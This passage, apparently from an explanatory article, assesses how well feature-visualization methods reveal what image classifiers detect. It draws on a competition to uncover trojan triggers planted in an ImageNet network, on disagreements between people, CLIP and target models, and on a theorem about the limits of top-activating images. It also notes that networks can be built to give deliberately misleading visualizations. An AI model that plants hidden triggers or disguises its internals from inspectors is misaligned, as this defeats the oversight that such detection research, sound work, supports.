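Casper and colleagues then challenged other researchers to beat the 49% that people had achieved with all nine methods combined. The competition ran from September 2023 to 22 March 2024, with a prize of $4,000 for the best new method. The organisers showed each entry's pictures or captions to 100 people and asked them the same questions as before.

MIT CSAIL lists four successful entries to the competition. RFLA-Gen2, from Yun and colleagues, came first and set a new record, followed in order by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues say that every patch and natural trigger has now been recognised by people with the help of at least one method, but that the style triggers remain hard to recognise.

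The entrants knew the twelve triggers while they developed their methods. They could adjust a setting, check whether the pictures looked more like a fork, and try again. The rules required working code, so no one could simply draw a fork, but they didn't prevent this kind of tuning. The record is therefore weaker evidence than if the entrants hadn't known the triggers.

A second challenge avoided this problem. The network contained four more natural trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret, and entrants could use any means to find them, with one guess per trojan. The secret triggers worked even less reliably than the known ones:

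- A spoon produced "lawn mower" in 24.2% of photographs.
- A carrot produced "drum" in 32.2%.
- A chair produced "coho salmon" in 17.6%.
- A potted plant produced "punching bag" in 40.0%.

Five entrants took part. The fifth, Hieu Minh Nguyen, used SNAFUE. Wrong guesses are in italics.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
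| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

Fifteen of the twenty guesses were right. This is better evidence that these methods can reveal an unknown trigger than the survey was, because the entrants had no list of options to choose from. But they knew that each trigger was a natural object, and they were specialists with full access to the network, so an ordinary viewer who saw only ten pictures might have done much worse.

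For some of the wrong guesses, SNAFUE probably found normal features of the target class instead of the trojan, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. "Christmas tree" was closer, because it is a plant, often in a pot, and an inspector who tested it on photographs might well have gone on to find the real trigger. The organisers accepted "flowerpot" but not "Christmas tree", which is reasonable, but which guesses count as correct can be a matter of judgement.

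The two entries that found all four triggers, RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, compared the trojaned network with a clean one. With so few entries this could be a coincidence, but the comparison removes the normal features of the target class, which seem to have misled SNAFUE. The comparison was possible because clean ImageNet networks are freely available. Someone who receives a suspicious model from an unknown supplier may have no similar clean model.

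TextCAVs came only third in the survey, so the method that best helps a specialist may not produce the clearest material for the public. Prototype Generation came last in the survey but still found three of the secret triggers.

These results are more than two years old, and a more recent assessment gives a reason not to dismiss TABOR's approach because of its low score. TABOR uses trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to a trigger. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds of TrojAI, the US research programme on trojans. The main task in those rounds was to decide whether a model contained a trojan at all. A pattern of noise can be enough for that, even if people can't tell from it that the trigger is a fork.

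### Planted trojans and real faults

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between the trigger and the output, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real fault. The association was clearly strong for the patches and styles, which worked almost every time, but less obviously so for the natural triggers. The chair trojan worked on fewer than one in five photographs of chairs, and four of the five entrants still identified it.

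The random target classes may make the task easier in another way. A fork stands out among pictures of cicadas because the two have nothing in common. Real faults often connect things that look alike. For example, tests with SNAFUE showed that black and white birds could make a classifier output "killer whale". Someone who saw black and white patches in pictures for the killer whale output would probably take them for part of a whale.

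If trojans are easier to find than real faults, a method that scores well on the benchmark may still miss real faults. A low score is more worrying, but Casper and colleagues hesitate to treat it as strong evidence against a method, because the test has only twelve trojans and the results may depend on details of the survey. A method may also have strengths the survey doesn't measure. For instance, Casper and colleagues suggest that Prototype Generation's weak priors may make it well suited to uncommon features.

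### Why more respondents wouldn't settle the ranking

With 100 people per question, the standard error of each score is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to be sure that the original RFLA showed the fork better than RFLA-Gen did. Whether it is the better method in general depends on how much its advantage varies from one trigger to another.

The original RFLA averaged about 6 points higher than RFLA-Gen, but its lead on individual trojans ranged from 97 points, for the fork, to −59 points, for the strawberry, with a standard deviation of 46. If we treat the twelve triggers as a random sample of those researchers might have chosen, the standard error of the average lead is about 13 points (46/√12). The 6-point lead is only about half that, so another set of twelve triggers could easily reverse it.

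The large differences are more reliable. The original RFLA beat the Fourier pictures of the class output by about 36 points, with a standard error of 11, so the result is unlikely to depend on the particular triggers. The evidence is enough to tell the best methods from the worst, but not to rank RFLA, RFLA-Gen, SNAFUE and the CPPN pictures of the class output against each other.

Recruiting more people would hardly help, because it would only measure the same twelve differences more precisely. If the original RFLA's lead really is 6 points and varies as much on new triggers as on these, the researchers would need about 240 triggers for that lead to be twice its standard error.

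## Why do people, CLIP and the target model disagree?

To test VITAL, Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then had both the target model and CLIP assign every picture to one of those classes. CLIP compared each picture with class names put into 80 different sentences. Both scores are accuracies, so they are easier to compare than the scores in the trojan benchmark, where Casper and colleagues compared people's accuracy with CLIP's confidence.

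| Target model | Pictures | Target model's accuracy | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | DeepInversion | 100% | 10% |
| DenseNet121 | MACO | 9% | 9% |
| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 100% | 59% |
| ConvNeXt | MACO | 66% | 7% |
| ConvNeXt | VITAL | 100% | 64% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44% | 4% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 100% | 68% |
| ViT-L-16 | Real photographs | – | 65% |

DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and ViT-L-16 is a large vision transformer. The real photographs are ones the transformer had already classified correctly.

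### Pictures that only some networks recognise

CLIP recognised a tenth of DeepInversion's pictures, although DenseNet recognised all of them. DeepInversion adjusts a picture until the target model gives it the intended class, so the 100% score mostly shows that the search worked and can't be used to tell good pictures from bad ones. With a ResNet-50 as the target model, generating the pictures one at a time instead of in batches of 64 cut CLIP's accuracy from 30% to 5%, while the ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 100%.

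A network can treat two images as the same even when people see nothing in common between them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), using synthetic inputs called model metamers. To make one, a program records a real image's activations in one layer, then searches for another image that produces the same activations there. If the match is exact, every later layer computes the same thing for both images. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their results. People could still recognise some metamers made from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Training networks to resist adversarial examples helped more than any other change, but it didn't close the gap between networks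 and people.

DeepInversion's pictures seem to have a similar problem. Görgün and colleagues plotted the target model's late activations for synthesized pictures of five dog breeds and for real photographs. The activations for DeepInversion's pictures fell among those for photographs of the right breeds, but the researchers found it hard to see a dog in the pictures.

Other networks can have as much trouble with metamers as people do. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes earlier evidence that other models are as suitable as people for judging metamers, and attributes the difficulty to quirks of the network that generated the images. If so, CLIP's 10% is a useful sign that DenseNet's response to these pictures isn't widely shared.

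But a whole family of networks may share some of these peculiarities. VGG-11 recognised 80% of the DeepInversion pictures that Yin and colleagues made from a ResNet-50, whereas CLIP recognised 30% in Görgün and colleagues' test. The two teams used different settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but VGG-11 and ResNet-50 were both trained on ImageNet and may rely on cues that CLIP doesn't use.

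ConvNeXt misclassified a third of the pictures MACO made for it, even though MACO had searched for images with a high logit for the intended class. Raising one logit doesn't guarantee that it ends up higher than the other 999. A ResNet-50, for example, gave the picture for "Maltese dog" a probability of 41% for "silky terrier" and 20% for "coral reef". Görgün and colleagues think irrelevant features in the pictures cause such errors. CLIP misclassified 93% of the ConvNeXt pictures, including most of those that ConvNeXt classified correctly.

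These MACO scores may not show the method at its best. Fel and colleagues reported that a separate network recognised 93% of the MACO pictures they made from a ResNet. In Görgün and colleagues' test, a ResNet-50 recognised 29% of the MACO pictures made from that same ResNet-50. The teams' settings or choice of classes must differ in a way that affects recognition, and resolution is one candidate. Görgün and colleagues also made MACO pictures at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which they found easier to read by eye, but the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 29% to 2% and CLIP's from 13% to 2%.

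Two graders can also have the same accuracy without recognising the same pictures. DenseNet and CLIP each recognised about 9% of the MACO pictures made from DenseNet, but these could be entirely different pictures. The target model's accuracy and CLIP's accuracy can also rank networks in opposite orders. ViT-L-32, another transformer, recognised 25% of the MACO pictures made from it, and CLIP recognised 18%. For ConvNeXt's pictures, the figures were 66% for ConvNeXt itself and 7% for CLIP.

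On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures slightly more often than real photographs. VITAL matches activations averaged over 50 photographs of a class, so its pictures tend to show what those photographs share. This makes the object easier to name than in a single photograph, which may show it from an odd angle, partly hidden or next to something else. The higher recognition rate therefore doesn't mean that VITAL's pictures are more realistic.

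### People's answers to VITAL's pictures

Görgün and colleagues also recruited 58 volunteers for a study in three parts:

- They saw the name of a class along with pictures from each method, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture fitted the name.
- They saw image patches that strongly activated a neuron inside the network, and rated how well the synthesized pictures matched them.
- They saw a picture with no hint and described it in a word or short phrase.

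VITAL did best in all three parts, so people and CLIP agreed on the best method. The ratings are the weaker evidence, because a person who has just read "espresso" is likely to see a cup in almost any brown, round shape.

Describing a picture without a hint is much closer to an inspector's task, but the researchers graded the answers automatically. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns text into embeddings, to measure how similar each answer was to the hidden class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for MACO or DeepInversion. At the 5th percentile, answers for VITAL still scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other two.

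These figures measure the similarity between people's answers and the correct label, as computed by the language encoder, not the share of people who were right. "Coffee" is a good answer for a picture of espresso and "tea" is a wrong one, but both are related to espresso, so the credit for each depends on the encoder as well as on what people saw. If a person had marked the answers right or wrong, the results could have been compared directly with CLIP's accuracy.

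In a second study, 42 people chose between two partly covered copies of a photograph, as in Fel and colleagues' test of MACO. The target model was a ResNet-50.

| Method | People, class outputs | People, inner neurons | CLIP, class outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% | 67% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – | 30% |
| MACO | 93% | 89% | 13% |
| Fourier | 90% | 87% | 7% |

People and CLIP were doing different tasks, so their large apparent disagreement about the Fourier pictures may not be real. People chose between two options and didn't need to name anything, while CLIP had to find one class among 1,000. People can also do their task quite well without help, since participants in Fel and colleagues' pilot study who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time. Görgün and colleagues report no such group. Their percentages for class outputs are consistent with 42 answers per method,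 in which case MACO and Fourier differ by a single answer. VITAL and DeepInversion both reached the maximum score, so the task couldn't show a difference between them.

For inner neurons, ranking the methods by the target model's activations puts a different method in second place. Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from synthesized pictures with those from the real images that activate each neuron most. The AUC was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for Fourier and 0.26 for MACO, where 0.5 would be a tie. MACO's pictures therefore usually activated the neurons less than those real images did, although people made good use of them.

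### Six raters and a disputed second place

People also disagree with one another. Zhou and colleagues ran their rating study of EnergyDPS on 100 of DINOv3's features. For each feature and method, four people and two AI models looked at a grid of four pictures without being told which method had made them. They described what the pictures had in common and rated how visible it was, from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear).

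| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | Diffexplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average rating. If the three methods were equally good and the raters judged independently, all six would favor the same method about once in 243 tries, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck.

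They split over second place, with four choosing MACO and two choosing Diffexplainer. Person 3 must have given the lowest mark to at least 98 of MACO's 100 grids, while Person 1 thought MACO nearly as clear as EnergyDPS. The order also depends on whose ratings are averaged. Zhou and colleagues' main results give people's averages as 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for Diffexplainer, which match the ratings of the first three people only. Including the fourth person changes the averages to 2.02 and 1.79, which puts MACO ahead.

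A hundred features are enough to show what these four raters thought, but four is a very small sample of people. Even if only half of all people would put EnergyDPS first, four people chosen at random would all do so about one time in 16. More features wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, and the two AI models don't add to the number of people sampled.

The AI models' average ratings for EnergyDPS were close to people's average of 2.88, but that is weak evidence that the models could replace people as raters. LPIPS also matched people's averages for whole networks but did poorly on individual units. To know whether GPT-5.4 and people rated the same features as clear, we would need the correlation between their ratings across the 100 features, which Zhou and colleagues don't report.

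The raters judged clarity, and the target model's activations could not have determined their ranking because the researchers had deliberately tuned the methods to activate the features about equally. The average activations were 16.5 for MACO, 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 15.3 for Diffexplainer. Ranking by activation alone would have put MACO slightly ahead, and people would have had good reason to disagree.

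Zhou and colleagues also used CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar the raters' descriptions were. The descriptions varied least for EnergyDPS's pictures and most for MACO's. But descriptions can also agree because they are vague. If everyone wrote "a colourful texture", the descriptions would agree perfectly and we would learn very little about the feature.

### Unfamiliar style and the wording of the options

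Synthesized pictures look strange, which probably lowers CLIP's scores for some of them, but two results suggest that this can't fully explain the low scores.

VITAL's pictures don't look like photographs either. Görgün and colleagues compare their style to Édouard Manet's paintings. CLIP still recognised 56% to 68% of them, depending on the network, so an artificial appearance alone clearly doesn't prevent it from naming an object. CLIP may recognise objects more easily in a painterly style than in repeated fragments, because the internet has plenty of paintings.

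The other result comes from the trojan benchmark. For the fork trojan, SNAFUE used real images from existing collections, which had none of the artefacts of a synthesized patch. After seeing them, 71% of people chose "fork", but CLIP's average confidence in "fork" was at most 5%. The images were only 64 pixels wide, which may have made them harder for CLIP.

The wording of the sentences given to CLIP may also contribute to the disagreement. It can't explain the differences between methods in Görgün and colleagues' test, because CLIP used the same 80 sentences for every method. With those sentences, CLIP recognised 71% of the real photographs that DenseNet classified correctly, 59% of VITAL's pictures and 10% of DeepInversion's.

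In the benchmark, CLIP matched pictures with words for all four natural triggers. Its average confidence was 54% for the sandwich but 3% for the fork, so using words instead of reference images doesn't explain the failure either, though the particular words might. If CLIP had been unable to interpret the fork pictures and had treated the eight options equally, its confidence in "fork" would have been 12.5%. Instead, it strongly favoured something else. Perhaps one of the wrong options described the rest of the scene better, or perhaps the word "fork" was a poor match for a small fork on a plate. Replacing one option at a time would show which explanation is right.

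### Ten pictures and one score

People saw all ten pictures at once, whereas Casper and colleagues usually averaged CLIP's confidence over the separate pictures. This step, called pooling, can give a low score to a set of pictures that people would recognize. If CLIP's confidence in "fork" is 0.9 for three clear pictures and 0.05 for seven bad ones, the average is 0.305, though a person seeing all ten may well answer "fork".

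Whether 31% is a good result depends on where the rest of the confidence went. If the seven bad pictures fit none of the wrong options in particular, each wrong option averages only about 10%, and "fork" is still CLIP's top choice overall. If all seven look like a rake, "rake" averages 67% and wins. Other ways of pooling give very different scores for the same pictures:

| How to combine the ten pictures | Score for "fork" if the bad pictures fit no option | Score for "fork" if the bad pictures look like a rake |
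|---|---|---|
| Average the confidences | 31% | 31% |
| Use only the most confident picture | 90% | 5% |
| Multiply the confidences and rescale | 97% | Less than 0.1% |

Multiplying the confidences treats the ten pictures as independent evidence, which makes three clear forks very persuasive when nothing else stands out. The result would be overconfident, because pictures from the same method tend to share the same flaws. It isn't clear which of these rules, if any, people use.

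Pooling probably lowered some of CLIP's scores, but it can't explain CLIP's failure on the fork. If CLIP had recognised even one fork picture with 90% confidence, the average for that method would have been at least 9%, but the highest average for any method was 5%. People may have combined weaker hints, such as tines in one picture and a handle in another, or they may have recognised forks that CLIP missed. Showing people one picture at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

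Combining captions can lose information too. Casper and colleagues tried to automate the last step of SNAFUE, in which a person looks at ten natural images and works out what they share. They used BLIP to caption each image separately and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to summarize the ten captions.

| What the researchers saw in the images | The network's mistake | The summary's subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | Envelope classified as carton | Cats |
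| Young children | Bicycle built for two classified as tricycle | Children and babies |
| Black and white birds | Classified as killer whale | Birds |
| Parallel lines | Classified as spatula | No clear common theme |
| Red or orange cars | Classified as fiddler crab | Vehicles, mainly cars |

The summaries worked when the shared feature was a kind of object, and failed when it was a colour or a pattern. The summary "birds" was accurate, but it left out the black and white colouring that makes the confusion with a killer whale understandable. A caption for a single image need not mention colour, and a summary can't recover what the captions omit. The images that shared parallel lines showed different objects, so their captions had little in common.

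Casper and colleagues judged that a person did clearly better than this combination. They tested five sets of images with models from around 2022. Later models can avoid the problem by looking at several images together, as GPT-5.4 and Gemini did in Zhou and colleagues' study, although nobody checked whether the models' descriptions were correct.

### When the grader helps to make the picture

A grader's score is less informative if the grader, or the information it will look for, helped shape the image. This happens, for example, when CLIP guides the search and then scores the result.

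*GLIDE* (2021), which describes an early text-to-image system, compares two ways of making a diffusion model follow a prompt. CLIP guidance nudges the image at each step to increase its CLIP similarity to the prompt. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between what the diffusion model predicts with the prompt and without it. CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much more, but people thought the images from classifier-free guidance were better and matched the prompts more closely. *GLIDE* suggests that CLIP guidance may have been finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used to score the images.

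That is plausible, because very small changes to an image can mislead CLIP. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), changing each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255 gave images of noise higher CLIP scores than the output of a leading image editor.

CLIP guidance can also produce a recognisable picture of the wrong thing. In Zhou and colleagues' shark experiment, the CLIP score rose from about 4 to 41 while the feature's activation barely changed. Using CLIP again to check the image for a shark would only measure how strongly the guidance had pushed the image towards one.

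FEUD, the competition entry that redraws a patch from a caption, has a milder form of this problem. Its caption comes from a tool built around CLIP, so if CLIP also graded the redrawn picture, a high score might show only that the diffusion model had followed the caption, which could itself be wrong.

CLIP took no part in making VITAL's pictures, but photographs of the right class did, and CLIP then has to name that class. Görgün and colleagues tested how much the photographs matter by adding images from other classes to the set for a ResNet-50:

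| Reference images | Target model's accuracy | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the class only | 99.9% | 67% |
| With 5 images from other classes | 100.0% | 61% |
| With 10 images from other classes | 99.8% | 56% |
| With 20 images from other classes | 99.9% | 47% |

Using five photographs of the class instead of 50 lowered CLIP's accuracy by 20 percentage points, to 58%, although the network, the unit and the method stayed the same. A good part of CLIP's score therefore reflects the reference photographs. The target model's accuracy hardly changed, so it gives no sign that the pictures had got worse.

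VITAL does more than copy its references. It still relies on the target model's activations, and even with 20 unrelated images, its pictures scored higher with CLIP than any other method's. But MACO gets no photographs of the class, so comparing the two partly measures the value of those photographs.

The measure of realism has a similar bias. Görgün and colleagues compared generated and real images using a ResNet-50's late activations, and when the target model was a ResNet-50, VITAL had matched activations in that same network. They acknowledge that this measure is aligned with VITAL's objective.

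### Checks that would separate the causes

To find out which cause matters, researchers need to change one part of the test and keep the rest fixed. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues did this for language models in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). They studied a procedure in which one language model describes a feature after reading texts that activate it, and another scores the description. They separately changed the wording of the description, the model that wrote it, the random selection of example texts and the collection the texts came from.

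They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the test changes, and a value near 0 means the scores are mostly noise. For a score based on predicting activations, the correlation was 0.86 in one language model and 0.93 in another when only the wording changed. The correlation was about zero in both models when the test used a new selection of example texts. Two of the other three scores showed the same pattern, and the third was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

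Across four collections of text, the average score for predicting activations stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 in the smaller model, so it barely reflected the large changes in how individual features ranked. The result may not hold for pictures, but it is a reason to test how the choice of ten pictures in a survey affects the scores before spending much effort on the wording of the survey's options.

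For people and CLIP, the following experiments would help:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Features peculiar to one network | Grade the pictures with a second network, trained the same way from a different random start | The second network fails along with CLIP and people |
| Features shared by ImageNet classifiers | Use the same second network | It recognises the pictures, but CLIP and people don't |
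| Unfamiliar style | Give real photographs of forks the colours and artefacts of the synthesized pictures | People still answer "fork", but CLIP no longer does |
| Wording | Keep the pictures and replace the options one at a time | CLIP's first choice changes, but people's doesn't |
| Pooling | Show people one picture at a time, and give a model that can compare images all ten together | The gap between people and machines shrinks |
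| CLIP guidance | Grade with people, or with a model unrelated to CLIP | The advantage of CLIP-guided pictures disappears |
| Reference photographs | Run VITAL with the same photographs through an untrained network | CLIP still recognises the class |

The test with an untrained network would be especially informative for VITAL. That network hasn't been trained on cicadas, so a recognisable cicada would have to come from the photographs. If the cicada were no longer recognisable, the target model's training must have contributed something.

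The benchmark's raw results may already contain some of the answers. CLIP gave a confidence for each of eight options, for ten pictures, nine methods and twelve trojans. That makes 8,640 numbers, which the published results reduce to 108. The raw results would show which wrong option CLIP favored over the fork, and whether people who got the fork wrong chose the same one.

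## Can a recognisable reconstruction misdescribe the network?

Even if people, CLIP and the target model all agree that a synthesized picture shows a cat, the picture could be a poor guide to how the network recognises cats, because the network may arrive at "cat" differently for the picture than for photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem in an ordinary classifier, and also proved a limit on what anyone can learn about a unit from the images that activate it most and least.

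### Comparing activations layer by layer

If photographs of cats activate the cat output through units for paws and whiskers, a faithful visualization of that output should activate many of the same units. As a sanity check, Geirhos and colleagues ran class visualizations and photographs through Inception-V1 and compared the activations in each layer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two images' activations are ordered from strongest to weakest.

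The raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even unrelated photographs produce somewhat similar activations. The researchers therefore rescaled it in each layer to

(v − d) / (s − d)

where v is the average correlation between visualizations of a class and photographs of that class, s is the average for two photographs of the same class, and d is the average for photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the visualization is as similar to the photographs as they are to each other. A score of 0 means that it is no more similar than a photograph of something else. If s is 0.5, d is 0.4 and v is 0.42, for example, the score is 0.2.

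Comparing every pair of photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so the study used ten random classes, with ten visualizations of each, and sampled the pairs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that a visualization of a cat was about as dissimilar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

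A low score in the earliest layers isn't very worrying, because those layers mostly detect edges and colours, and a picture could get those wrong and still be useful. The low scores in the middle layers matter more, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to parts of objects. The rise near the end is less reassuring than it looks, because the search was designed to produce a high class output.

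An image encoder can place two images close together because of different features in each. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) makes sparse edits to a white canvas until an encoder places it close to a chosen photograph. When some of the photograph was then mixed into the edited canvas, the similarity often dropped sharply, and it recovered only once the photograph made up most of the blend. If the two images had been similar for the same reasons, the blends should have stayed close to the photograph.

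Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the visualizations failed the check only because they look unfamiliar to the network. They repeated the photograph comparisons with a newer version of ImageNet and with NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO class still produced much more similar activations than visualizations and photographs of the same ImageNet class did, so unfamiliar subjects can't explain the result. But NINCO consists of photographs, so the control doesn't show how the network would respond to a good drawing of a cat, which people would accept as accurate.

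The researchers conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad claim to base on one method, one network and ten classes. A visualization that scores 0 may also still have something in common with photographs of the class. A photograph of a pizza shares ordinary lighting and texture with a photograph of a cat, so a cat visualization that had whiskers but lacked that lighting and texture could get the same score as the pizza. Still, the check gives good reason to doubt that a recognisable picture shows what the network uses in photographs.

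### Two units with the same best image

The theorem concerns the more basic problem that knowing where a function is largest and smallest doesn't tell us its values anywhere else. Suppose two units respond to forks, and let x be the fraction of the image that a fork covers. The first unit's activation is x⁴ and the second's is 1 − (1 − x)⁴.

| Share of the image covered | First unit | Second unit |
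|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because both activations increase steadily with x, a perfect search would return a fork filling the frame as the best image for both units and an image with no fork as the worst. But when a fork covers half the image, the first unit barely responds and the second responds almost as strongly as it can. The pictures don't show this difference, so no one can use them to work out whether a fork beside a dinner plate will affect the network.

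A viewer who always guesses 0.5, the midpoint between the two extremes, is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule based only on the two extreme images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error. In the example, any guess for x = 0.5 will be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of the two units, and replacing 4 with a higher power brings this error closer to 0.5. A viewer can't even be sure from the images which extreme a new activation is closer to. These results hold for neural networks in general and for much simpler functions, including ones that only increase.

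They even hold for linear units with more than one input. Earlier, the optimized image for a linear unit was a picture of its weights, but that result depended on fixing or penalizing the length of the input. If each pixel only has to stay between 0 and 1, then 6x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 6x₂ both have their maximum at (1, 1) and their minimum at (0, 0), even though the first unit gives 6 and the second gives 1 when only the first pixel is on. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a suitable penalty could make the weights recoverable again.

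Another solution is to know how quickly the activation can change. If a unit's activation goes from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its slope is never steeper than 1.2, its value at x = 0.5 must be between 0.4 and 0.6. If the slope can be 2 or more, the value could be anything from 0 to 1. Activations in ordinary networks can change very quickly, as adversarial examples show. This may partly explain why people learned more from synthetic images of a network trained to resist such examples.

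Natural examples have the same limitation, because the top photographs also describe only the top of the range. They do pass the sanity check automatically, since they are photographs. Researchers can also build networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their normal behaviour, so anyone inspecting a network from an untrusted supplier has to consider deliberate deception as well as an unlucky choice of unit.

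### How much the worst case matters

The theorem shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. Training may tend to produce units whose responses are easy to predict from their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues accept this possibility but note that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn. Working out how often networks learn them would require a much better theory of training than anyone has.

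Borowski and colleagues found that people predict activations better than chance with synthesized images, which is evidence that trained networks are not the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a viewer's way of reading the images can work for one unit and fail for another with the same extremes, and the viewer has no known way to tell which kind of unit it is. They are right, but the human experiments used units from real networks, and people couldn't have done well on average if most of those units were misleading. The better reason for caution is that accuracy with synthetic reference images fell almost to chance on photographs that produced less extreme activations.

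If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should predict units closer to linear more accurately. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in Inception-V1, using human scores from the 2023 study. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit, optimized them further, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradients turned less during the first few steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the relationship weakened when later steps were included, and a second measure, based on how far the whole optimization path strayed from a straight line, had a correlation of only 0.02. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

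Newer methods may also do better on the sanity check. The correlations that Tagade and Rumbelow published for Prototype Generation give a score of about 1.4 when put into the formula. Their comparison differs slightly from Geirhos and colleagues', and they tuned their method on this kind of similarity, but the result suggests that activation maximization doesn't have to fail the check.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a method that passes even more clearly. It starts from a photograph instead of noise and raises the unit's activation while penalizing changes to the activations in one of the network's layers. With a moderate penalty, its images were, on average across all layers, more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. Conventional visualizations again did badly. Starting from a photograph and applying this penalty make a good score much easier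 to get, so the result is weaker evidence than if the method had started from noise.

A recognisable image can still misdescribe the network. When the program altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the "school bus" output, it added bus-like features, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends showing the changes only in areas that already influenced the output.

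It also describes a small test of whether the images help people. Participants saw an image that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two similar images also did. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with the unit's top photographs and 58.4% with accentuated images. The paper reports the improvement as significant (p = 0.021), but each score has a reported standard error of about 5 points, so a difference of 2.5 points could easily arise by chance.

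VITAL should also do well, because it is designed to match activations from real photographs. When Görgün and colleagues plotted five dog breeds, VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the right groups of photographs, while the Fourier pictures collapsed to a single point away from all of them. But the plot covers only the second-to-last layer, where even older visualizations had become more similar to photographs in Inception-V1. Görgün and colleagues also found that matching only the first and last blocks of a ResNet-50 was enough to make good pictures. Running the check on the blocks in between would be a stronger test, because it would show whether the similarity extends to layers that the search didn't match.

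A visualization can pass this check and still mislead viewers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One of its units responds only to the grass, but the visualization shows a realistic cow in a field. The picture passes because the network processes it just as it processes the photographs, yet almost every viewer will conclude that the unit detects cows.

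Methods that produce natural scenes are the most likely to cause this mistake, because they tend to include the cow whether or not the unit responds to it. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* visualises what excites small parts of the human visual cortex. It leaves out natural-image constraints because they may make the images unfaithful to the model, although the images can be harder to recognise without them.

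### Units that respond to several things

A single picture can also mislead even when everything in it excites the unit. For example, one unit in *Zoom In* responds to both cats and cars. Let c measure how clearly an image shows a cat face and t how clearly it shows the front of a car, each from 0 to 1.

Suppose the unit's activation is the larger of c and 0.9t, where c and t measure how clearly an image shows a cat and a car. The best image then shows only a cat. A viewer would expect cars to have no effect, although a clear picture of one produces 90% of the maximum activation. If the activation is c + t instead, and the image has room for both, the best image combines a cat with a car. Few photographs contain both, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the unit responds only when both are present. Generating several varied images helps in the first case if the search finds the car.

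Even a single object can produce several separate peaks in a unit's response. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) examined how units in two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, respond as an object rotates, and found that their responses typically rose and fell several times. Most neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects, respond best to one view and gradually less as the object turns away from it. A picture synthesised for one of the classifier units would show the object at one angle, but not that the unit also responds to quite different angles.

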